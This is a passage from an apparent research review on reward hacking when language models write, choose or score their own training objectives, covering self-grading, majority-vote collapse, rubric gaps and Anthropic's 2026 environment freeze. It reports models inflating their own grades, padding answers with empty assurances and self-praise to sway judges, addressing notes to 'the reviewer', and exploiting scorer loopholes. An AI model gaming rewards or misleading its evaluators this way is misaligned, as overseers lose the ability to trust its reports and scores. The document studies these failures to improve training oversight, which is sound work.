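Shi and colleagues started from three openly available models and tested each on eight benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were competition mathematics, one was a set of graduate-level science questions, and one was a set of programming problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Further training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
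|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Public mathematics problems (DAPO) | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Self-labelled tasks (R-Zero) | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Hand-made environments (RLVE) | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| Self-made environments (EvoEnv) | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

Across three models, self-made environments beat hand-made ones by 2.8, 5.6 and 3.7 points. Hand-made environments helped the weakest model slightly and made the other two worse. Public human data and self-labelled tasks lowered all three models' average scores, and the human data lowered them the most.

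On the science questions, hand-made environments did better than self-made ones for two of the three models. Three of the eight benchmarks rest on a single run, and the results table has no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be noise. The self-made environments' lead in the average is harder to dismiss because it appears for all three models.

Shi and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct during training on 50 hand-written environments it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 80.4% with EvoEnv and stayed near 72% with a fixed set of environments. This helps to rule out the worst explanation, that the solver simply learned the quirks of its own faulty scorers, because tricks specific to those scorers would not have helped with scorers that people wrote. Meanwhile, the model's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the new environments kept getting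 harder, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the model was getting worse.

### What differed besides the author

The most important confound is that EvoEnv's pool kept changing to suit the solver, while the comparison used a fixed set of hand-made environments. *RLVE* shows that adaptation can matter even when people write all the environments. Each of its 400 environments has an adjustable difficulty, such as the length of the list to be sorted. The difficulty rises one level when the model solves at least 90% of the hardest current problems. In a test with the same hand-made environment, this schedule worked better than fixed difficulty ranges, which either became too easy or wasted much of the training on problems that were too hard.

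*RLVE* also reports that hand-made environments improved a small model that had largely stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training. Training on these environments raised the model's average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. Hand-made environments therefore do not always lower the scores of well-trained models, although scores did fall in the EvoEnv comparison.

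Shi and colleagues call their hand-made training "fixed-environment". Even if the difficulty still rose within each environment, the kinds of task stayed the same, whereas EvoEnv kept adding new ones. Separating the effect of this adaptation from that of machine authorship would require at least one more arm, such as a frozen set of machine-written environments or a hand-made set that people keep extending. Without one, adaptation could explain some or all of EvoEnv's lead.

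People also contributed a lot to the "self-made" environments. They supplied ten example environments, four adapted from programming competitions and six written from scratch, and designed the admission tests and the reward for writing environments. Shi and colleagues found that the full system improved Qwen3-4B-Thinking by an average of 2.4 points on seven benchmarks. The gain fell to 0.5 points when they removed the part of the reward for validity and suitable difficulty, and to 0.6 when they removed the part for novelty. Like Eureka, the experiment supports machine authorship only under rules that people set.

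The experiments were also small, with models of 4 or 8 billion weights trained for 100 steps each. Longer training gives the solver more chances to find a rare loophole. A more capable model might write better scorers, but it would also be better at exploiting the flaws that remain, and these results don't show which effect would be larger.

All eight benchmarks measure whether the model gets the right answer. Shi and colleagues did not count how often the solver exploited a faulty scorer, or test whether it became more likely to cheat elsewhere. The higher scores show that enough of the reward was sound to improve the model's reasoning. A minority of environments could still have taught it to cheat, because useful practice in the others could easily outweigh any resulting loss in scores. On added risk, the experiment is mainly evidence that machine-written checkers can be good enough to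 learn from.

### Letting the policy choose its own tasks

A more cautious arrangement lets the model choose its training tasks while people control the scoring. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, tested this on a puzzle in which several agents must cross a grid to their goals without colliding or falling into holes. People wrote the program that generates the puzzles. After each round of training, the policy read a summary of its failures and chose new settings for the next 4,000 puzzles. For each of eight grid sizes, it set the share of puzzles of that size, the density of holes, and how often an agent would have to wait for another to pass. It could not change the reward or the evaluation puzzles.

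The policy trained on puzzles with two agents. Chen and colleagues then tested it on puzzles with three, four and five agents. The table shows the percentage of its answers that were valid.

| Who chose the settings | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Nobody: one random choice, then fixed | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The original model, before training | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
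| The current policy | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| The current policy, given full details of the training method | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

The policy's choices worked better than a random setting, and it chose better after training than the original model did. But the study had no human designer for comparison, so it can't show that the model is a better designer than an expert. A person who looked at the same failures might have chosen equally well or better. Chen and colleagues also tried six versions of the information they gave the policy and adopted the one that did best on the evaluation puzzles, which probably inflates the result. The method is sensitive to this information, as the last row shows. When the policy also received the details of the learning algorithm and reward, its choices led to worse results than the random setting.

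In one of the six versions, which is relevant to self-scoring, the policy wrote a summary explaining each choice and was given that summary in the next round. This version ranked fifth, apparently because the policy followed its earlier explanation when the new failure data supported a different choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs evidence independent of its own earlier explanations.

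They also argue that the arrangement does not allow reward hacking, since the policy can't alter the reward function. This is reasonable for their experiment, which didn't reward the policy for its choice of settings. The argument would be weaker if a developer trained the policy to choose settings that raise its training score. The policy could then fill the next round with tiny grids with no holes and score very well without learning much, even though the rule for scoring each puzzle stayed correct.

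### How often machine-written environments work

EvoEnv's environments are very short programs. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied longer ones, small text-based games that averaged about 470 lines of code in the final collection. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to build a game for each of 100 themes, then put the games through three checks. First, a simple agent played each game to see whether it crashed. Next, a program tested whether the game could produce levels with reachable goals. Finally, two models of different ability played the game, and the researchers discarded it if the weaker model consistently earned more.

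| Source of the themes | Ran without crashing | Produced valid levels | Passed the two-model check | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only (75) | 88.0% | 97.0% | 70.3% | 60% |
| Model, with human review (25) | 96.0% | 95.8% | 87.0% | 80% |
| All (100) | 90.0% | 96.7% | 74.7% | 65% |

The percentages for the second and third checks cover only the games that reached them. Human review seems to have helped, mainly by removing vague or contradictory rules from the themes before any code existed. With only 25 reviewed themes, part of the 20-point difference could be chance. Each game cost $4.12 on average, a small fraction of what companies usually pay for a task, although many of those tasks are far more complex than a small text game.

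Some of the 65% of games that passed may still have loopholes. The two-model check is meant to detect rewards that have little to do with skill. A stronger model is often better at finding loopholes, so a game with a serious one could pass because the stronger model exploited it. The games also came with code that estimated the highest possible reward, and agents occasionally beat the estimate with strategies it had not accounted for. Those strategies weren't necessarily cheating, but they show that a game's author can misjudge what its rules permit. Zhang, Peng and colleagues did not put hand-made games through the same checks, so there is no human failure rate to compare with the 35%.

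### Rubrics for goals that code cannot check

Most of what people want from a language model has no exact answer that a program can compare. Developers often score such work with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and use another model as judge. In the simplest form,

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 6/9, or 0.67. Whoever writes the rubric decides which criteria to include and how many points each is worth, so far more human intent can be lost than in a sorting task.

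Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a fair training comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of these conversations, varying the source of the reward, and tested it on 1,000 others with the physicians' rubrics.

| Reward used in training | Test score |
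|---|---|
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| No rubric: the judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones when the model could see a reference answer, which substituted for expert guidance. Without reference answers, they did 2.8 points worse. Physicians also wrote the test rubrics, which probably favoured the human-written rubrics and makes the near-tie more impressive.

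Gunjal and colleagues measured quality in their main evaluations with GPT-4o mini, the same judge they used in training. A policy that had learned to exploit that judge's habits could have kept its advantage in the evaluations. The comparison therefore can't rule out that one kind of rubric encouraged more reward hacking than the other.

The gap is much larger when a model has only the instruction to work from and the cases are difficult. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. Seven judge models tried to pick the same answer without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with one written by people. They were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.3% without a rubric, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with a human one.

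In one of their examples, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total scores higher. In another example, a user asks for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric requires the answer to admit that this is unrealistic, but the model-written rubric requires complete coverage, so the honest answer fails. If developers used the model-written rubrics in training, they would reward a model for inventing facts and promising too much.

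The gap between human-written and model-written rubrics was widest on safety questions. With rubrics that Gemini 3 Flash wrote using one method, the judge picked the right answer in 25.3% of the safety pairs, compared with 91.3% with human-written rubrics. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model's criteria were pointing the judge toward the wrong answer. The generated rubrics often left out when a model should refuse, which the human rubrics included. Safety pairs made up only 7% of the collection, or about 80 pairs, but the same pattern appeared with several methods.

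Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed around 57% even when it used more computing power to write more rubrics for each question, whereas just two human-written criteria gave 75.4%. This suggests that the model's rubrics kept missing the same important points.

The 22-to-28-point gap may not apply to ordinary training. The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs, many of which had a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident. The human rubrics also received more care. Two people each wrote a rubric for every question, and a senior reviewer combined them. People had also chosen the better answers, which gave the human rubrics an advantage, although for alignment, a rubric is largely meant to agree with people's considered judgement.

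*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a study of automatic marking, found a less consistent difference. Replacing human rubrics for students' short answers with model-written ones sometimes reduced performance, most clearly in one part of one dataset. The paper suggests that a model may lack information about what a teacher meant a question to test, so its rubric may use the wrong features to separate good answers from weak ones.

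Better methods have only partly narrowed the gap. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft several rubrics, add missing criteria and remove criteria that weak answers satisfied too easily. They then used the generated rubrics and experts' rubrics to rank answers from eight models. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, compared with 0.36 for rubrics from a single draft.

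That agreement is weak, but the study doesn't report how well two experts' rubrics would agree, so it is hard to say how far 0.43 falls short of human performance. Human rubrics also had problems. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry section of one benchmark because its expert rubrics contained vague criteria and inconsistent precision requirements. They also found that the human-written example answers in HealthBench did not score highly on its own expert rubrics.

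Even rubrics that agree only loosely with experts can provide useful training. After training on the generated rubrics, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 20.5% higher on physicians' rubrics. A rubric can do poorly at ranking the answers of eight stronger models and still train a small model well enough, perhaps because it is easier to tell the small model's good answers from its bad ones. As the trained model improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler and the rubric has to make finer distinctions. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, which they say still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

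## Experiments in which a model scores its own work

A policy cannot change frozen scoring code or a written rubric during training. In self-scoring, the model's own judgement supplies the reward, with no external check. This is the extreme case of machine authorship, but it also gives the policy control over its own score, which is a separate danger. Several experiments help to distinguish the two risks.

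### Why inflated grades pay

Africa and Ting proved that a model does best by inflating its own grade under three conditions. Each round of training pays a reward between 0 and 1, and:

1. some action, such as giving itself full marks, always earns a reward of 1;
2. an honest attempt at the task earns at most r on average, where r is below 1;
3. the inflating action is available in every situation.

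The policy values a reward t rounds ahead at γᵗ times its face value, where γ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy that inflates its grade in every round therefore has a total value of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward. A policy that works honestly for one round and then does whatever pays best gets at most r from the first round and γ/(1 − γ) from all the later ones. Inflating in that first round is better by at least

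1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

The gain from inflating scores is always above zero, whatever weight the policy gives to future rewards. The incentive is strongest where honest work scores lowest. If honest summaries earn 0.2 on average, inflating gains at least 0.8 per round. On arithmetic that the model gets right 99% of the time, the guaranteed gain is only 0.01.

The lemma describes the best policy under this reward, which training may not find. It also doesn't imply that the model will stop doing the task, because a correct answer with full marks also earns 1. But a bad answer with full marks earns just as much, so the reward no longer favours good answers. The proof doesn't depend on who designed the grading system, so the lemma would still apply if a person had written every rule and left the policy to fill in the mark.

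### Separating control from overconfidence

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The source of the reward varied:

- **External reward.** The reward came from a known answer or, for summaries, from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.
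- **Ignored self-grade.** The model also graded its own answer, but the reward still came from the external measure.
- **Self-grade as reward.** The model's grade was its reward.

On summarisation, Llama's accuracy was about 0.20 with the external reward. When its own grade was the reward, that grade rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. With the self-grade as reward, inflation was about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on sentiment.

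A model may overrate its work even when the grade doesn't affect its reward, so high grades alone wouldn't prove that the reward caused the inflation. The ignored-grade condition measures this tendency with the same grading prompt and the same two steps, and differs only in that the grade doesn't become the reward. Inflation in this condition was about 0.55 on summarisation and close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. Using the grade as the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summarisation and nearly all of the 0.20 on sentiment.

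The 0.55 figure may exaggerate the models' overconfidence. ROUGE rarely gives even a good summary a score near 1, so a model could reasonably grade a decent summary at 0.75 and still appear to inflate its score. This limitation matters less when comparing the two conditions, because both used ROUGE.

Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 0.75 while the model inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflation as two sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that the reward no longer depended on the answers, so training put no particular pressure on Mistral to lose a skill it already had. Answers could also drift under such a reward, as Llama's summaries may have done.

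Africa and Ting caution that removing the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how people use its self-assessments might inflate them to influence whether developers release it. Their experiment was too small and simple to test this.

### What a majority vote rewards

Developers can avoid asking for a grade by having the model answer each question many times and rewarding the most common answer. The hope is that agreement is a sign of correctness. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied this and other rewards that come only from the model itself. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

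Suppose the correct answer is 15, but five of the model's eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. Each wrong answer earns 1 and each correct answer earns 0.

He and colleagues proved where this leads. Let p be the probability that the policy gives its majority answer. The training method maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A step that fully optimised this target would change p to p′, where

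p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

The factor e^(1/β) is greater than 1, so the odds of the majority answer go up. A real training step covers only part of the distance from p to p′, but p still approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every step covers at least a fixed share of the distance. For example, if the factor were 3 and every step covered the full distance, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. The policy ends up giving only the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not that answer is correct.

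The method can therefore improve a model's accuracy without teaching it anything new about the subject. A model that gets a question right in 60% of its attempts will come to get it right almost every time. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, its accuracy on that question will fall to zero.

The theorem's assumption of a stable majority is safest when the model makes many attempts. He and colleagues checked it on four mathematics problems with 1,024 attempts per step. The majority answers did not change, and their probabilities rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. In another test, they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to correct on two problems and from correct to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only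 increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

In longer runs on about 17,000 problems, majority voting consistently did as well as training on known answers at first, but then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. He et al. varied the settings extensively, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer did not collapse within 600 steps, whereas training on 512 or more did. The small sets probably did not collapse because they changed the model's behaviour on a few problems without changing it much elsewhere.

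He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and its scores on other mathematics tests still improved. A benchmark gain is therefore weak evidence that the reward was correct. This is also a reason for caution about the gains from self-made environments.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) describes the simplest way for a model to game a majority vote, which is to answer 0 to every problem. Its attempts then always agree and earn the full reward. The paper's alternative also rewards reasoning whose intermediate steps point steadily towards its final answer. A small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 51.8% for one trained on known answers. That is impressive for a reward that uses no labels, but it doesn't rule out a later collapse. He et al. place this reward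 in the same family as majority voting but did not include it in their collapse experiments.

### How R-Zero's labels got worse

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, gave majority voting a harder job by having a model write the questions as well. They started with two copies of the same model. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question ten times. If a share p of the answers match the most common one, the challenger earns

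1 − 2|p − 1/2|

before a deduction for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. A question enters the solver's training only if between three and seven of the ten answers match, and the most common answer becomes its label.

The rule finds questions at a useful level of difficulty, but a majority vote is unreliable on those questions. When Huang and colleagues compared the labels with answers from GPT-4o, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Gemini gave lower figures and a steeper fall. Both reference models make mistakes, so the decline is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

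Huang and colleagues also tried having one model both write and answer the questions. The table uses Gemini's check of the labels and gives the average score on mathematics benchmarks, which was 42.6 before training.

| Round | Correct labels, separate models | Benchmark score, separate models | Correct labels, one shared model | Benchmark score, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
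| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

With separate models, the score kept rising until the third round, when about half the labels were wrong, and then it dropped. Wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation, because a much smaller model started to get worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its biases.

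The shared model had worse labels in every round, and its score declined after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that it was overconfident about questions it had written. This supports the worry that a writer and a policy work badly together when they have the same blind spots. However, the shared model also had to learn two jobs with one set of weights, which may explain some of the difference.

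EvoEnv's frozen scorers avoid this particular decline because they don't rely on a vote. Both systems have machine authors, so machine authorship alone can't explain the difference.

### Judges that a policy learns to please

A judge that reads the whole solution should be harder to fool than a vote. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a model on school mathematics with such a judge. For each solution, an evaluator answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the current version of the model being trained.

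Africa and Ting's training reinforced the grade along with the answer, so the model could learn directly to give itself full marks. Rentschler and Roberts reinforced only the solution, so their model had to write something that made "Yes" more likely in order to raise its reward.

At first, the easiest way for the model to raise its reward was to solve the problem. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching that of a model trained on known answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times.

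Rentschler and Roberts added three frozen models from other developers as judges and averaged their verdicts with the model's own, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found wording that most of the judges scored favorably.

The researchers got much better results by showing the evaluator, but not the policy, the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems. When it had only 1%, accuracy fell slightly but did not collapse.

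Rentschler and Roberts think that the known answers anchored the evaluator's idea of correctness. The incentives may also have changed. Let q be the share of problems with known answers, g the reward that persuasive nonsense gains on the other problems, and l the reward it loses when the evaluator can see that the answer is wrong. Nonsense pays on average only if

(1 − q) × g > q × l

Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 90% for an honest solution and 99% for persuasive nonsense. On the logarithmic scale, g is about 0.095. If the evaluator knows the answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 99% for a correct solution but only 0.1% for a wrong one, l is about 6.9. With these invented figures, nonsense slightly raises the expected score when q is 1%, but when q is 10%, the expected loss is about eight times the expected gain.

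This argument holds only if the policy can't tell which problems have known answers. A model that could recognise them might solve those honestly and fool the evaluator on the rest. The remedy also suits mathematics better than many other tasks, because a solution can be checked against a single correct number. Summaries and medical advice can't be checked that way.

The same kind of exploit appeared in a much larger project. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions, such as what a terminal would print after a command. A language model judged each prediction on five qualities, including its factual accuracy and its consistency with earlier events. The trained model learned to insert praise for its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key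 terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The team's main remedy was a rule-based check, in which code supplied with some training examples tested the prediction and gave it either full marks or nothing. The team weighted the judge's scores and this check at nine to one, so a fairly small external component served as the anchor here too. The team also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, so praise in those places earned nothing. Finally, it removed the policy's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction, so the policy couldn't use it to argue for a higher score.

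Some forms of self-judgement have worked without any known answers in the reward. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model proposed an expression, then judged in a separate step whether it was correct. Around training step 200, the model began to exploit errors in this judgement, and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy later recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising.

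Countdown is the best evidence that self-scoring can work. The lemma doesn't apply to it, because the policy isn't guaranteed full marks for any expression it writes. The arithmetic is also easy to check, so the judge makes fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit. Still, the smaller of the two base models succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

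### Whether authorship or control causes the damage

Grading with a frozen copy of the model separates authorship from control, because the judge is still a machine but the policy can no longer change it. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference in accuracy between the live evaluator and a frozen copy during a run of ordinary length. But freezing did not reliably prevent a decline, since accuracy peaked and then fell with frozen evaluators from two other model families.

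The policy could not change those evaluators' weights, but it wrote the text they judged, so it had partial control over its score. A model that states its own grade has complete control. A policy scored by a separate judge has to find wording that persuades it, which takes longer. If code compares the answer with a fixed number, persuasive wording has no effect, and the policy needs either the right answer or a bug in the code.

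The most encouraging evidence for machine authorship comes from a system designed around this problem. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, trained a challenger, a solver and a judge together. They retrained the judge on pairs of answers but did not let its own scores decide which answer in a pair was better. They used two rules for that:

- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver trains to answer questions well.
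- An answer assembled from the solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the solver's direct answer to the whole task.

The solver improved through all ten rounds when the judge was updated during training. With a frozen judge, it stopped improving after about three rounds and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Theory suggests that people can help by repeatedly updating an objective if they can see what it has missed. In this experiment, updates made without people also helped, apparently because the rules added information that the judge's scores lacked.

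The rules were not always right. Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge which answer in each pair was better. In the first round, it chose the answer built from subtasks only 21% of the time, so most labels favouring that answer were probably wrong. Its agreement with those labels passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. Meanwhile, its agreement with the rule that favours the solver fell from 88% to about 66%. A fixed rule for ranking answers can become more or less accurate as the models change.

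J-Zero also had some outside influences. Its judge began as an existing reward model, and the researchers used benchmark scores to decide when to stop. The solver trained for only 150 steps over ten rounds. The most stable majority-vote training lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing, so J-Zero may not have run long enough to show the same problem, although steps in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

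An external check can also reward behaviour that people don't want. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the policy the correct answer along with each training problem, then replaced those answers with random ones in testing. A policy rewarded for matching the true answer had learned to copy whatever answer it received and justify it, even though it could not change the known answers used to score it. The researchers trained another policy using a machine judge, which they asked to check whether the reasoning led logically from the question to the answer. That policy solved more than 80% of the test problems despite the misleading answers. The machine judge worked better because a person had told it to assess the reasoning.

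These experiments suggest that most of the danger comes from the policy's control over its own score. Machine-written objectives trained models well for long periods when the reward was tied to something the policy could not influence, and the worst failures occurred when it was not. But none of the experiments tested human judges under the same training pressure. People might have noticed the empty assurances in the mathematics solutions sooner, or a policy might have learned to persuade them in subtler ways.

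Authorship still matters indirectly. People can't grade millions of attempts during training, so a developer who relies on them has to prepare answers, tests or a reward model in advance. A language model can grade every attempt as it arrives, and the cheapest one to use is often the model already in training. Machine authorship therefore makes it much easier to build a training process with no external check, although such a check is still possible.

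## Evidence on speed: objectives produced faster than they can be checked

Machine authorship also increases the number of objectives a developer can produce. EvoEnv, for example, accepted 840 new environments in 100 training steps. Anthropic's review of its training environments fell behind in spring 2026, which is the best public evidence on whether checking can keep up.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

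Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August, after several incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It also describes problems in training that began months earlier.

In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from a point before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

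By then Anthropic had an automated system that reviewed every environment before and during training, but by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each environment the system flagged, and reward hacks and configuration errors appeared faster than staff could remove or fix them. Some runs had also trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the mistake to configuration errors in the software behind its production environments.

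In April, Anthropic froze all changes to those environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, wrote a specification that every reward and environment must meet, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

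These environments were already in production, so the earlier review had missed their flaws or hadn't dealt with them. The 10% figure is therefore closer than most published numbers to the rate at which flaws survive review. It still overstates the share that taught the model to cheat, because some of the flagged tasks were simply broken.

Human reviewers also dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. More automation would not obviously fix this problem. Other flawed environments went undetected. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the gaps in it contributed to the ones that occurred.

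The account does not specify who or what wrote the environments. The volume alone doesn't show that machines wrote them, because a company can buy human-written tasks in bulk. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Even at $2,000 per task, half of that would pay for 250,000 tasks. The episode is strong evidence that volume can overwhelm review, but not that machines write worse environments than people. It counts against machine authors only to the extent that they increase the volume, which seems likely given how cheaply they work.

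### What happens when review falls behind

The number of flawed objectives that go unnoticed depends heavily on review, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose people write 1,000 objectives, 10% of them are flawed, and reviewers catch 90% of the flawed ones. A machine writes 10,000 objectives and only 5% are flawed, but reviewers have time to check 2,000 of them.

| Arrangement | Flawed objectives written | Flawed objectives that enter training |
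|---|---|---|
| People write 1,000 and reviewers check them all | 100 | 10 |
| A machine writes 10,000, reviewers check 2,000, and the developer uses the rest unchecked | 500 | 410 |
| A machine writes 10,000 and automated review checks them all | 500 | 50 |
| A machine writes 10,000 and the developer uses only the 2,000 that reviewers checked | 500 | 10 |

In the second arrangement, the reviewers miss 10 of the 100 flaws in the objectives they check, and the 8,000 unchecked objectives contain another 400. In the last arrangement, the developer throws those 8,000 away, which leaves the same number of flaws as with human authors and about twice as many objectives to train on. Fast writing therefore does harm only when the developer trains on objectives that nobody has checked. This is tempting when the objectives are already written and competitors are moving quickly.

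The third arrangement assumes that automated review is as good as human review, but the evidence is mixed. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent at Meta build benchmarks, which need tasks and grading criteria just as training environments do. Language models then reviewed the benchmarks and caught some serious faults, including evidence files that gave away the answers and a cited book chapter for which the agent had saved only a university home page. Without human direction, however, the agent's benchmarks failed these reviews more often and were much too easy. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the one the agent designed alone, compared with 65.9 on one for which a person had supplied detailed instructions and sources. Li and colleagues also found that current agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks, the skill most important for automated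 review.

People who review automated flags may start to dismiss them too readily if many are false alarms. Suppose 500 of 10,000 objectives are flawed, and the automated system flags 90% of the flawed ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 450 flawed objectives and 475 sound ones, so more than half of its warnings are false. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct warnings, another 90 flawed objectives enter training, and the total rises from 50 to 140. The share of false warnings grows as the author improves. If only 1% of the objectives were flawed, about 85% of the warnings would be false.

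Automatic tests can also pass flawed environments. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted to see at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts at a task, partly as a sign that the task is possible. But if the only way to pass is to cheat, one successful cheat makes the task look feasible. Anthropic lists environments that are impossible to solve without cheating among the defects that contribute most to misaligned behaviour.

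### Whether the number or the share matters

With full automated review, 50 flawed objectives enter training instead of 10, but they make up 0.5% of the objectives the machine wrote, compared with 1% for the human authors. Whether this is better or worse depends on how the developer uses the extra objectives.

If the total amount of training stays the same, the smaller share is probably an improvement. Suppose the model makes a million attempts, spread evenly. It then makes roughly 1,000 attempts at each human-written objective or 100 at each machine-written one. Suppose also that any attempt at a flawed objective has a 0.1% chance of finding the loophole. The chance of finding a given loophole at least once is

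1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with human-written objectives

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10% with machine-written objectives

The model would find about 6 of the 10 human loopholes and about 5 of the 50 machine loopholes. It would also spend half as much of its training on flawed objectives.

If the developer instead scales up training so that each machine-written objective also gets 1,000 attempts, the model finds about 32 loopholes. It also gets ten times as much sound practice, but nobody knows how much sound practice it takes to offset what the model learns from exploiting a loophole. In OpenAI's goblin case, a reward for one rarely used personality changed the model's style everywhere, so even a small share of training that rewards cheating may not be safe.

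The calculation also treats each loophole as separate, and it is less reassuring if all 50 come from one blind spot.

For some flaws, the risk depends only on the number of flawed environments, not on their share of the total. An environment accidentally connected to the internet can lead to an attack on a real company the first time a model exploits it, and thousands of sound environments don't undo that. The share of flawed environments is a reasonable guide to what a model learns on average, but not to the risk of accidents during training.

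### A loop that repairs its own checkers

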